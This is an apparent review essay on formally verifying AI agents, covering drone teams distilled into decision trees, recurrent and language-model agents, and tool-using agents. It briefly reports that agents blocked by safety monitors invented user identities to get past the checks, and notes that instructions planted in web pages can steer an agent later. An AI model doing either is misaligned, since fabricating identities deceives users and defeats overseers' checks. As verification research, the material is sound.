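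Even with 97.9% agreement, the two can disagree many times in an episode. If disagreements were independent, a drone would have about a 1.4% chance of completing 200 steps without one (0.979²⁰⁰). For a team of five, which makes 1,000 decisions in a full episode, the chance would be less than one in a billion. After the first disagreement, the team may reach states that it would never have reached with the trees in control.

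Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's failure probability exceeds the tree's by at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate. Here that is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. They acknowledge that this bound is useless, since no probability can exceed 1. For a team of five, the calculation should include all 1,000 decisions. Proving a collision probability below 1% this way would require a disagreement rate of at most 7 in a million. They tested agreement on 20,000 decisions, which is far too few to establish such a low rate.

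They also report that only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, which they say explains why the collision results match so well. That is still about 1.5 close-range disagreements in every full episode with five drones. The tree may also be less accurate at close range than elsewhere. For example, if drones make 1% of their decisions there, the tree gets about 15% of them wrong.

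An average agreement rate can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which one policy almost always agrees with the original but earns nothing, because its few mistakes come at the points where they matter most. Another policy in the example often disagrees with the original but earns nearly the full reward. Their method therefore trains the tree more heavily on states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward, whereas Farooq and Iqbal count every disagreement equally.

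The networks also have memory, which the trees can only partly reproduce. The drones' communication method builds on Farooq and Iqbal's *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026), in which an agent's messages depend on a hidden state carried over from previous steps. The trees receive only a short record of recent actions and rewards. A tree can therefore receive the same input in two situations where the network would act differently.

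The best evidence about the networks is a simulation of 10,000 episodes with five drones. The networks did better than the model predicted on all six properties that Farooq and Iqbal compared, including collisions. Every difference in their results is larger than its 95% confidence interval, although they write that the differences for the safety properties lie within the intervals. The difference for collisions is only just larger (0.1 points, with an interval of ±0.09). The model therefore differs measurably from the networks, even if it has so far erred on the cautious side.

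A collision rate of 0.2% means about 20 episodes had a collision. The Clopper-Pearson interval puts the networks' true collision probability below about 0.31% with 95% confidence. The simulation therefore supports the claim that the collision probability for five drones stays under 1% in these conditions, without any trees or model checking. The trees can help people understand what the drones do and which pairs are at risk, but they don't make the claim about the networks more certain.

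### The behaviour of the other drones

In each pair's model, the remaining drones move according to estimated probabilities. These depend only on a drone's region of the grid, its number of neighbours and its distance from them, which gives 48 combinations. The calibration episodes covered 44 of these, with a median of 87 observations each. A combination can include both harmless and dangerous situations, and the estimate averages over them, so it isn't an upper bound on how badly a neighbour could behave. The joint check of three drones needed no estimates because it included all three in full.

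Farooq and Iqbal try to put an upper bound on the resulting error. They assume each pair's probability is off by at most 0.08 percentage points, so the error over 21 pairs is at most 1.68 points. In the June 2026 version of the paper, they conclude that the total for seven drones would still be well below 1%. But adding 1.68 points to 0.41% gives 2.09%, more than twice the limit. The same calculation for five drones gives 1.1%, which is also over the limit.

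The 0.08 figure probably doesn't belong in this calculation. It first appears as the change in the whole team's collision probability after halving the calibration data. It is also larger than any single pair's collision probability in the team of seven (0.008% to 0.042%). If a 0.08-point change for ten pairs means 0.008 points per pair, 21 pairs add about 0.17 points, and the total is 0.58%. The conclusion may therefore be right even though the published calculation contradicts it. But a change observed in one test is not a bound on the error, so neither calculation proves that the team meets the limit.

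The size of the pair models is also puzzling. Two drones on 400 cells have 160,000 joint positions, and Farooq and Iqbal report about 160,000 reachable states for each pair. But their state variables also include messages, captured targets and a step counter that goes up to 200. With the counter, a pair that can start almost anywhere should have millions of reachable states. Farooq and Iqbal planned to release their code when the paper was accepted, which would let others check what the models contain.

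### Eight, nine and ten drones

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the team size, so the summed probability eventually passes 1% unless the risk per pair falls fast enough. Farooq and Iqbal give the example of ten drones, which would pass 1% with a risk of 0.03% per pair. In their own results, the risk per pair averages about 0.04% with three drones, 0.03% with five and 0.02% with seven.

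| Drones | Pairs | Sum at 0.03% per pair | Sum at 0.02% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 0.84% | 0.56% |
| 9 | 36 | 1.08% | 0.72% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| 11 | 55 | 1.65% | 1.10% |

Nobody knows which column is more accurate. The average risk per pair fell as the team grew, but the grid stayed the same size, so larger teams are more crowded and the trend could reverse. To check eight drones, researchers would need new trees and new estimates of the neighbours' behaviour, which would require simulating eight drones.

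When the sum passes 1%, the method can no longer prove that the team meets the limit, but the team may still meet it. The sum counts an episode twice if two pairs collide in it, so the true probability can be lower. But double counting makes little difference when collisions are this rare, unless they tend to happen together. If each pair in a team of ten drones had an actual collision risk of 0.03%, and the pairs collided independently, the team's collision probability would be 1.34%, which is over the limit.

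Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking groups of nearby drones jointly, or using a tighter formula than the union bound. Either would remove some of the double counting. With three drones, the sum was 1.2 times the result of the joint check. If the ratio were the same with ten drones, the real probability would still be about 1.1%.

### Starting positions and other limits

All these probabilities are averages over random starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal describe the positions as uniform over the grid, but there must be a further restriction. If five drones started in independently chosen cells, two would share a cell at the start in about 2.5% of episodes, which is eight times the reported collision probability. Their separation result suggests that the drones also start some distance apart. If the required separation is two cells, as in one of their examples, random placement in different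 cells would violate it at the start in about 17% of episodes, but violations occur in only 2.8% of episodes in the model.

The results therefore don't apply to drones that take off close together. Farooq and Iqbal list these clustered starts as uncovered, along with starts near the boundary and deliberately bad starts. They point out that users can enter different starting positions and run the model checker again without fitting new trees, but the trees and the neighbour estimates would still come from the old episodes. Since 68% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred where a drone had at least three others in communication range, the trees may match the networks less closely for clustered starts.

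The study also used only one communication range and a simple grid. Farooq and Iqbal propose dividing continuous space into cells, which they expect to increase the number of states by a factor of 10 to 100. But real drones move between grid points and between time steps. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues note that dividing continuous time into steps weakens the guarantee for the original system. They also show that verifying decision-tree policies over unlimited time is undecidable even for very simple motion.

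### What would turn the result into a proof

The simplest change would be to control the drones with the trees, as Bastani and colleagues did with their agents. Disagreements between the trees and the networks would then no longer matter. The team would probably capture all three targets less often, since the model predicts a rate of 43.8% with the trees, compared with 48.2% for the networks in simulation. Engineers would also have to ensure that each drone can compute the features its tree uses. For instance, one of the most important features is the distance to the nearest target, but a drone can see targets only within two cells.

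Verification would still need a bound on the neighbours' behaviour instead of an estimate. A model of two drones could let the others take any action their trees allow and compute the worst case, though the result might be too pessimistic to be useful. Farooq and Iqbal suggest assume-guarantee contracts, such as a guarantee that a drone within three cells sends an "avoid" message at least 90% of the time. Someone would have to prove that every drone meets the guarantee.

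They also suggest replacing each estimated probability with a 99% Clopper-Pearson interval and having the model checker use the worst case, which would give a guarantee with a confidence level. They expect the intervals to be 0.03 to 0.05 wide and the five-drone bound to rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%. But with 87 observations, even the narrowest possible interval is about 0.06 wide, and the interval for an action taken half the time is about 0.28 wide, so the bound could be considerably higher than 0.8%. Even if the forecast is right, the seven-drone figure would rise to about 1.1% if it increased in the same proportion.

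For three drones, it may be possible to check the networks themselves. Gross and Spieker build their models directly from the trained policy, and Gross, Schmidl and colleagues applied model checking to cooperative teams in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*. In the drone task, nothing in the environment is random after the start. If the networks also choose their actions and messages without randomness, each starting arrangement leads to exactly one run, even if the networks have memory. Three drones can start in different cells in about 64 million ways. At a million steps a second, simulating all of them for one placement of the targets would take about three and a half hours and give the exact collision probability. Five drones have about 10¹³ starting arrangements, so the same check would take more than 60 years.

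## Agents with memory and agents built on language models

The drones' networks had a memory that the decision trees could only partly reproduce. Most agents built on language models also have a memory, because the language model reads a growing record of the task before each action. An exhaustive check can include this memory, but the number of states then grows with the length of the task even if the environment stays the same. The check also needs a complete model of the environment, which rarely exists outside games and toy grids.

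### Memory as part of the state

If an agent's choice depends on what it saw earlier, its position alone doesn't determine what it will do, so a checker must include the agent's memory in the state when it builds the induced Markov chain. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes such an agent as a function that takes the current observation and the memory, and returns an action and an updated memory. The environment's state and the agent's memory together determine what can happen next.

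On the frozen lake, an agent that remembers every cell it has visited is in a different state for every route it could have taken. Each step can end in any of up to three cells, so there are up to 3²⁰ routes of 20 steps, or about 3.5 billion, although the lake has only 16 cells.

A memory of fixed size limits this number, but the limit is usually very high. The eight-bit counter in the corridor multiplied the number of states by at most 256. A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers that it passes from each step to the next. A list of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 1,024 bits, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ different memories. The checker needs to consider only the memories the agent can reach, and different histories may lead to the same memory, but nothing guarantees that this happens often.

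Language-model agents usually keep their memory as text, including instructions, tool output and their own earlier messages. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, says a model can choose from about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Ten tokens can therefore form up to 10⁵⁰ texts. Many of those texts lead to the same action, and the checker could treat them as one case if the agent had no memory. But text that stays in memory can affect any later action, so the checker has to treat each text as a separate case.

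Longer tasks can also bring out new behaviour. Suppose an agent's record holds at most 50 messages, and the first is an instruction to ask before deleting files. When message 51 arrives, that instruction drops out of the record. An exhaustive check of every task with up to 50 messages may therefore find no violation, even though a 51-message task in the same environment produces one. For an agent with memory, the extension argument has to treat a longer task as a larger environment, because Premise 4 must cover memories that no checked task can produce.

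### Proofs for recurrent networks

Hosseini and colleagues studied recurrent agents whose networks and environments are piecewise linear. They showed that an algorithm can always decide whether a property holds over a fixed number of steps. No algorithm can decide every case over unlimited time, but two techniques can settle some of them.

One way to disprove the claim that an agent always reaches its goal eventually is to find a run that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory, without ever reaching the goal. The agent can then repeat that loop forever. The memory must match because an agent that remembers its first visit to a place may act differently on the second.

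The other technique looks for an inductive invariant, here a set of pairs of states and memories that contains every starting pair and that no step can leave. If all the pairs in the set are safe, the agent is safe in tasks of any length. This is a genuine extension from short tasks to long ones, and Hosseini and colleagues obtained it for a small network:

| Task | Agents | Recurrent layers | Time covered | Result |
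|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | Two of 16 units | Unlimited | Proved within 12 seconds for each of four angle limits |
| Cart-pole | 1 | One of 32 units | Unlimited | Two of four checks unfinished after 10,000 seconds |
| Lunar Lander | 1 | Two of 32 units | 10 steps | Settled in 396 to 553 seconds |
| Simple Spread | 2 and 4 | Two of 8 units | 9 steps | Run time grew almost exponentially with the steps |

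The cart-pole proofs assume that the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright, and they use a simplified version of the physics in which straight pieces replace the curved equations of motion. For Lunar Lander, ten steps cover only a small part of a landing, though an older method took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds to check them and another didn't get beyond five steps.

In Simple Spread, a team of agents has to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent's network receives the positions of all the agents and landmarks, which is 8 numbers for a team of two and 16 for a team of four. The two teams therefore need different networks, and a proof about the smaller team does not apply to the larger one.

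### Sampling the memories an agent can have

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) fix one observation, such as an obstacle straight ahead, and estimate what share of the memories the agent could have at that moment would lead to a bad action. They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Some earlier tools give each number in the memory a range of possible values, but most combinations within those ranges may never occur, so these tools raise false alarms.

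Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, runs the trained policy and collects the memories that arise. It then trains a classifier to recognize such memories, samples memories that the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to the bad action. They derive error bounds with a confidence level, and report that the method works for cooperative teams on which earlier tools were too pessimistic or didn't apply at all. By the Okamoto bound from the first section, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the memory is.

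But the result covers a single decision, and it measures how much of the memory space is unsafe rather than how often the agent reaches the unsafe part. Unsafe memories that fill 1% of the space could arise in half of all runs. For a team, the method reports only the worst agent's unsafe share, although the agents' risks can add up.

The formal definition also measures the error as a fraction of the whole memory space. Marzari and Marchesini describe the memories that can occur as a lower-dimensional part of that space, so a 1% error could cover more of the space than all the memories the agent can reach. The estimate is therefore informative only if the classifier identifies the reachable memories well. The classifier learns from histories that arose during training, and a longer task or a larger building can produce memories unlike any of them.

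### Small language models on three checked tasks

In October 2025, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, avoided the memory problem by giving language models none. They extended COOL-MC so that a language model could take the place of the trained network:

1. An encoder turns the current state into a prompt with the rules of the task and a request for one action.
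2. The language model answers.
3. A parser extracts the action from the answer. If it can't find a valid one, it may use a default action.
4. From there, the check continues as it does for a trained network.

A language model normally draws its next token at random from a probability distribution. Gross and colleagues fixed the seed of the random number generator, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. This makes the agent an ordinary policy without memory, which Storm can check exactly, regardless of the language model's size.

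One study compared five small open models with networks trained by reinforcement learning, using the probabilities of falling into the water, running out of fuel and going bankrupt.

| Policy | Frozen Lake | States reached on the lake | Taxi | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 | 17 | 0 | Unfinished after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 17 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
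| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0.18 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

On the lake, an agent that picked every direction at random would fall in with probability 0.986, so four of the language models did hardly better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger or newer models. Gross and colleagues wanted to show that the check is feasible, and they didn't try to find good prompts.

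The time a check takes depends mainly on how quickly the language model answers. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of the lake, or about 15 minutes per state. At that pace, the 27,856 states of the bridge policy would take 290 days. Gemma 3n took 3 seconds for the same 17 states and would need less than an hour and a half for the bridge policy. Both models ran on a single ordinary computer, so faster hardware would shorten these times.

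A result also applies only to the random seed used in the check, because a different seed can produce different answers and therefore a different policy. If the agent draws new random numbers when it is used, the check has to cover every answer it might give, as in Gross and Spieker's check of randomized policies. Gross and colleagues couldn't do this for their language models because the software that ran them didn't provide token probabilities.

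### A safe agent that never leaves the top row

Mistral has the best result on the lake, with no chance of falling in, but it must also have no chance of reaching the goal. It reached only four states, and the shortest route from the start to the goal passes through seven cells.

The map shows what the model did. The holes are in cells 5, 7, 11 and 12, counting from 0 in the top left corner. The only way to avoid them and visit exactly four cells is to answer "up" in every cell of the top row. The border blocks the upward move, and the slippery ice pushes the agent left or right, so it drifts along the top row forever. This produces a chain with 10 transitions, the number that Gross and colleagues report.

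This agent is correctly judged safe, but an agent that stood still would be too. A combined requirement, such as reaching the goal without falling in, gives a more useful comparison. Mistral's probability of doing so is 0, and the trained network's can be as high as 0.82. The bankruptcy results should be read with the same caution, because a trader who never buys anything can't lose money.

The taxi results for the language models and the trained network aren't directly comparable. The prompt gave the language models the location of the petrol station, their own position and the fuel level, but didn't mention passengers. All five chains were unbranched paths of at most 11 states, while the trained network reached 252. DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers on a path of only six states, so its perfect score reflects both the model and the fallback rule.

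These results make Premise 1 of the extension argument true but nearly useless. Mistral's policy is unlikely to be safe in a larger environment that requires it to move, because the small check included no cases of it moving near a hole.

### A larger grid needs another prompt

The prompt for Frozen Lake lists the four holes, the goal (cell 15) and the rule that "down" adds 4 to the position. On an eight-by-eight grid, the goal would be cell 63, "down" would add 8, and the list of holes would be different. Since the policy consists of the encoder, the language model and the parser, changing the prompt changes the policy, even if the language model stays the same.

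Designers could treat the prompt as a template that a program fills in for any grid. The whole environment family would then have one policy, but a check of the small grid would still cover only 16 of that policy's prompts. The check would include none of the prompts for the larger grid, so nothing would support Premise 4.

A local prompt that describes only the four neighbouring cells would avoid this. Each cell is ice, a hole, the goal or a border, so there are at most 4⁴ = 256 such prompts, however large the grid is. Even at 15 minutes per answer, collecting all the answers would take less than three days, and they would determine the agent's action in every cell of every grid. Premise 4 would then be true by enumeration, as it was for the corridor agent with two sensors.

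The answers might still be bad. In the small grid, cell 6 lies between two holes, and no direction is certain to keep the agent out of them. A proof for larger grids would need a condition on where the holes are, or a policy that avoids such cells. A policy that sees only neighbouring cells may not be able to recognize them in time. The agent might also wander forever without finding the goal. The method works only if the designers can leave everything else out of the prompt, which is the opposite of how people usually use language models.

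### Agents that use tools

Agents that write software or handle customer requests have both memory and a large set of possible actions. According to Dantas and colleagues, verified systems of this kind handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a programming task can take more than 100 and a research task more than 500. None of the 38 studies in their survey exhaustively checked an agent at that scale, and the survey reports that none applied PRISM-style probabilistic model checking to the agents' plans. The study of the three small tasks, which isn't among the 38, applied this kind of checking to agents without memory.

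Two systems in the survey do not predict the language model's output. AgentVerify places the model inside a finite-state machine and allows it to output anything. AgentProof analyses the workflow graph, which sets the order in which tools and models can run. The analysis took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a requirement for human approval.

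Such a proof can survive a longer task or a change of language model because it doesn't depend on what the model outputs. If every path to the payment tool in the program goes through approval, no text the model writes can create a path that skips it. Premise 4 then concerns the program around the model, as it does with a shield. But this works only for rules the program can enforce itself. Whether a payment goes to the right person depends on the model's judgement, and a model that may output anything can get it wrong. AgentProof also needs a finite graph that exists before the agent starts, whereas most deployed agents choose each step as they go.

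The survey's proposals for longer tasks use the methods of the earlier sections:

- **Refinement.** The checker would begin with a coarse model that leaves out low-risk actions, such as queries that only read data, and add detail when it finds a false alarm. None of the studies had tried this for language-model agents.
- **Contracts.** Each segment of a plan, or each agent in a team, would have its own assumptions and guarantees. AgentProof checks segments separately, but combining contracts for segments that an agent makes up during a task remains an open problem.
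- **Templates.** A checker would verify a general plan once, and each specific plan would only have to match it. This is also untried.

Memory complicates the first of these proposals. A query that reads a web page changes nothing on the web, but it adds text to the agent's record. If the page contains instructions that the agent later follows, the query was a high-risk action, and a model that omits the query would miss the failure.

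AgentVerify and AgentProof check rules about memory, tools and human approval separately and then combine the results. This makes the rules easier to update, but it doesn't make a larger environment easier to check, because it divides the rules rather than the environment.

Blocking unsafe actions while the agent runs is the most mature approach in the survey, but it has a problem that shields on a grid don't have. In one study of customer-service tasks, monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents invented user identities to get past the checks. Dantas and colleagues suggest that each refusal becomes part of the agent's record, and that the agent then makes more mistakes because records with refusals may have been rare in training. Nobody has tested this explanation. The study used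 two fairly small open models and one benchmark, and the survey gives its finding the lowest certainty rating.

The survey's claims about what nobody has tried are also somewhat uncertain, because a single reviewer selected the 38 studies and a repeat search in September 2026 found ten relevant papers that the first search had missed.

### Proofs relative to a model of the world

The frozen lake has a complete model because it exists only as a model. Nobody has written a complete model of the environment of an agent that reads email and runs commands on a company's servers, but premise 2 of the extension argument would have to relate that environment to a small one that someone has checked.

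In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for proofs even in such settings. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Such a model only has to include everything that can really happen. As with a simulation relation, it can also include things that can't, so it doesn't have to predict the world exactly. For example, a braking shield needs an upper limit on the stopping distance but doesn't need to model the tyres. Writing the model down also lets other people inspect its assumptions and look for gaps, which they can't do with a list of successful tests.

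Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022), in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the environment of an AI system is often not fully known. The designers of a self-driving car may be unable to list all the objects and people that matter, let alone describe how they behave. This is worse than not knowing a probability, because a model can use a wide range in place of an uncertain probability, but widening the range doesn't account for an object missing from the model, such as a door.

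They suggest working out which assumptions the proof needs and monitoring them while the system runs, as in the taxiing plane example. Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the two positions are compatible, although a monitor can't check assumptions that nobody wrote down.

Dickson (2024) is more pessimistic in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. These are convincing objections to a guarantee such as "this system will never contribute to a pandemic", which would require a model of biology and human behaviour. They are much weaker objections to "no payment leaves without approval", which depends mostly on a program that engineers control.

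A model of an environment can be wrong about where the environment ends. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that test environments they had assumed were closed had connections to live systems. A model of the closed environment would have no states for those systems, so even a flawless check of it would have proved nothing about what agents could do in them.

If people can't write a world model, they may be able to learn one. Dantas and colleagues propose learning a Markov chain from records of an agent's past tasks and then checking requirements such as "the probability of accessing data without logging in is below 0.01". This would build on ProbGuard, which learns such a chain and warns when a violation becomes likely. In tests with household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. AgentGuard learns a Markov decision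 process while the agent runs and keeps checking it.

These results support using learned models for warnings, but they are not enough for a proof. A Markov chain requires the next step to depend only on the current state, but a language-model agent's next step depends on its whole record. A chain with the states "logged in" and "not logged in" averages over all the records in the data. In the example of the agent with room for 50 messages, data from shorter tasks contains no unapproved deletions, so the learned chain gives them probability 0. A model checker would confirm that figure for tasks of any length.

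A language model could also write the world model from a description in ordinary language. The survey cites the Planetarium benchmark, on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output followed the rules of the language in 96.1% of cases but described the right problem in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got 34.2% right. Newer models may do much better, but a checker can still accept a file that describes the wrong problem.

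### An incompleteness theorem

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that safety verification has a limit that neither better models nor faster computers could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program prints them, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan combines an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy into one text x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output satisfies the policy. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system, no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" has a proof in that system once n is large enough.

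The proof is short:

1. Suppose the formal system proves such statements for arbitrarily large n.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of a statement "P(x) and K(x) > n" for a given n, and then prints x.
3. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log n bits to write down.
4. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits. But it prints x, so K(x) is less than n, which contradicts the statement it found.

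The argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on the safety policy. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that a formal system can't prove "K(x) > n" for large n, and adding another claim, about safety or anything else, can't make the statement easier to prove.

Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the safe cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that an output is safe without proving anything about its complexity. If the policy is that a car's speed must not exceed 50, the verifier only has to compare one number with 50, however complicated the rest of the scene is. One proof can also cover cases of every complexity. The safety proof for the corridor agent with the repaired counter never uses the corridor's length, so it holds for every length, including those with a million random digits.

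Hasan recommends attaching a proof of safety to each output instead of relying on one general verifier. That can be a good design, but it wouldn't get around the supposed limit, because if a formal system couldn't prove that some output was safe, there would be no proof to attach.

For some policies, such as one that requires a program to run forever, there are programs that satisfy the policy but can't be proved to satisfy it. This is due to undecidability, as in Apt and Kozen's theorem, and doesn't affect exhaustive checks of finite models.
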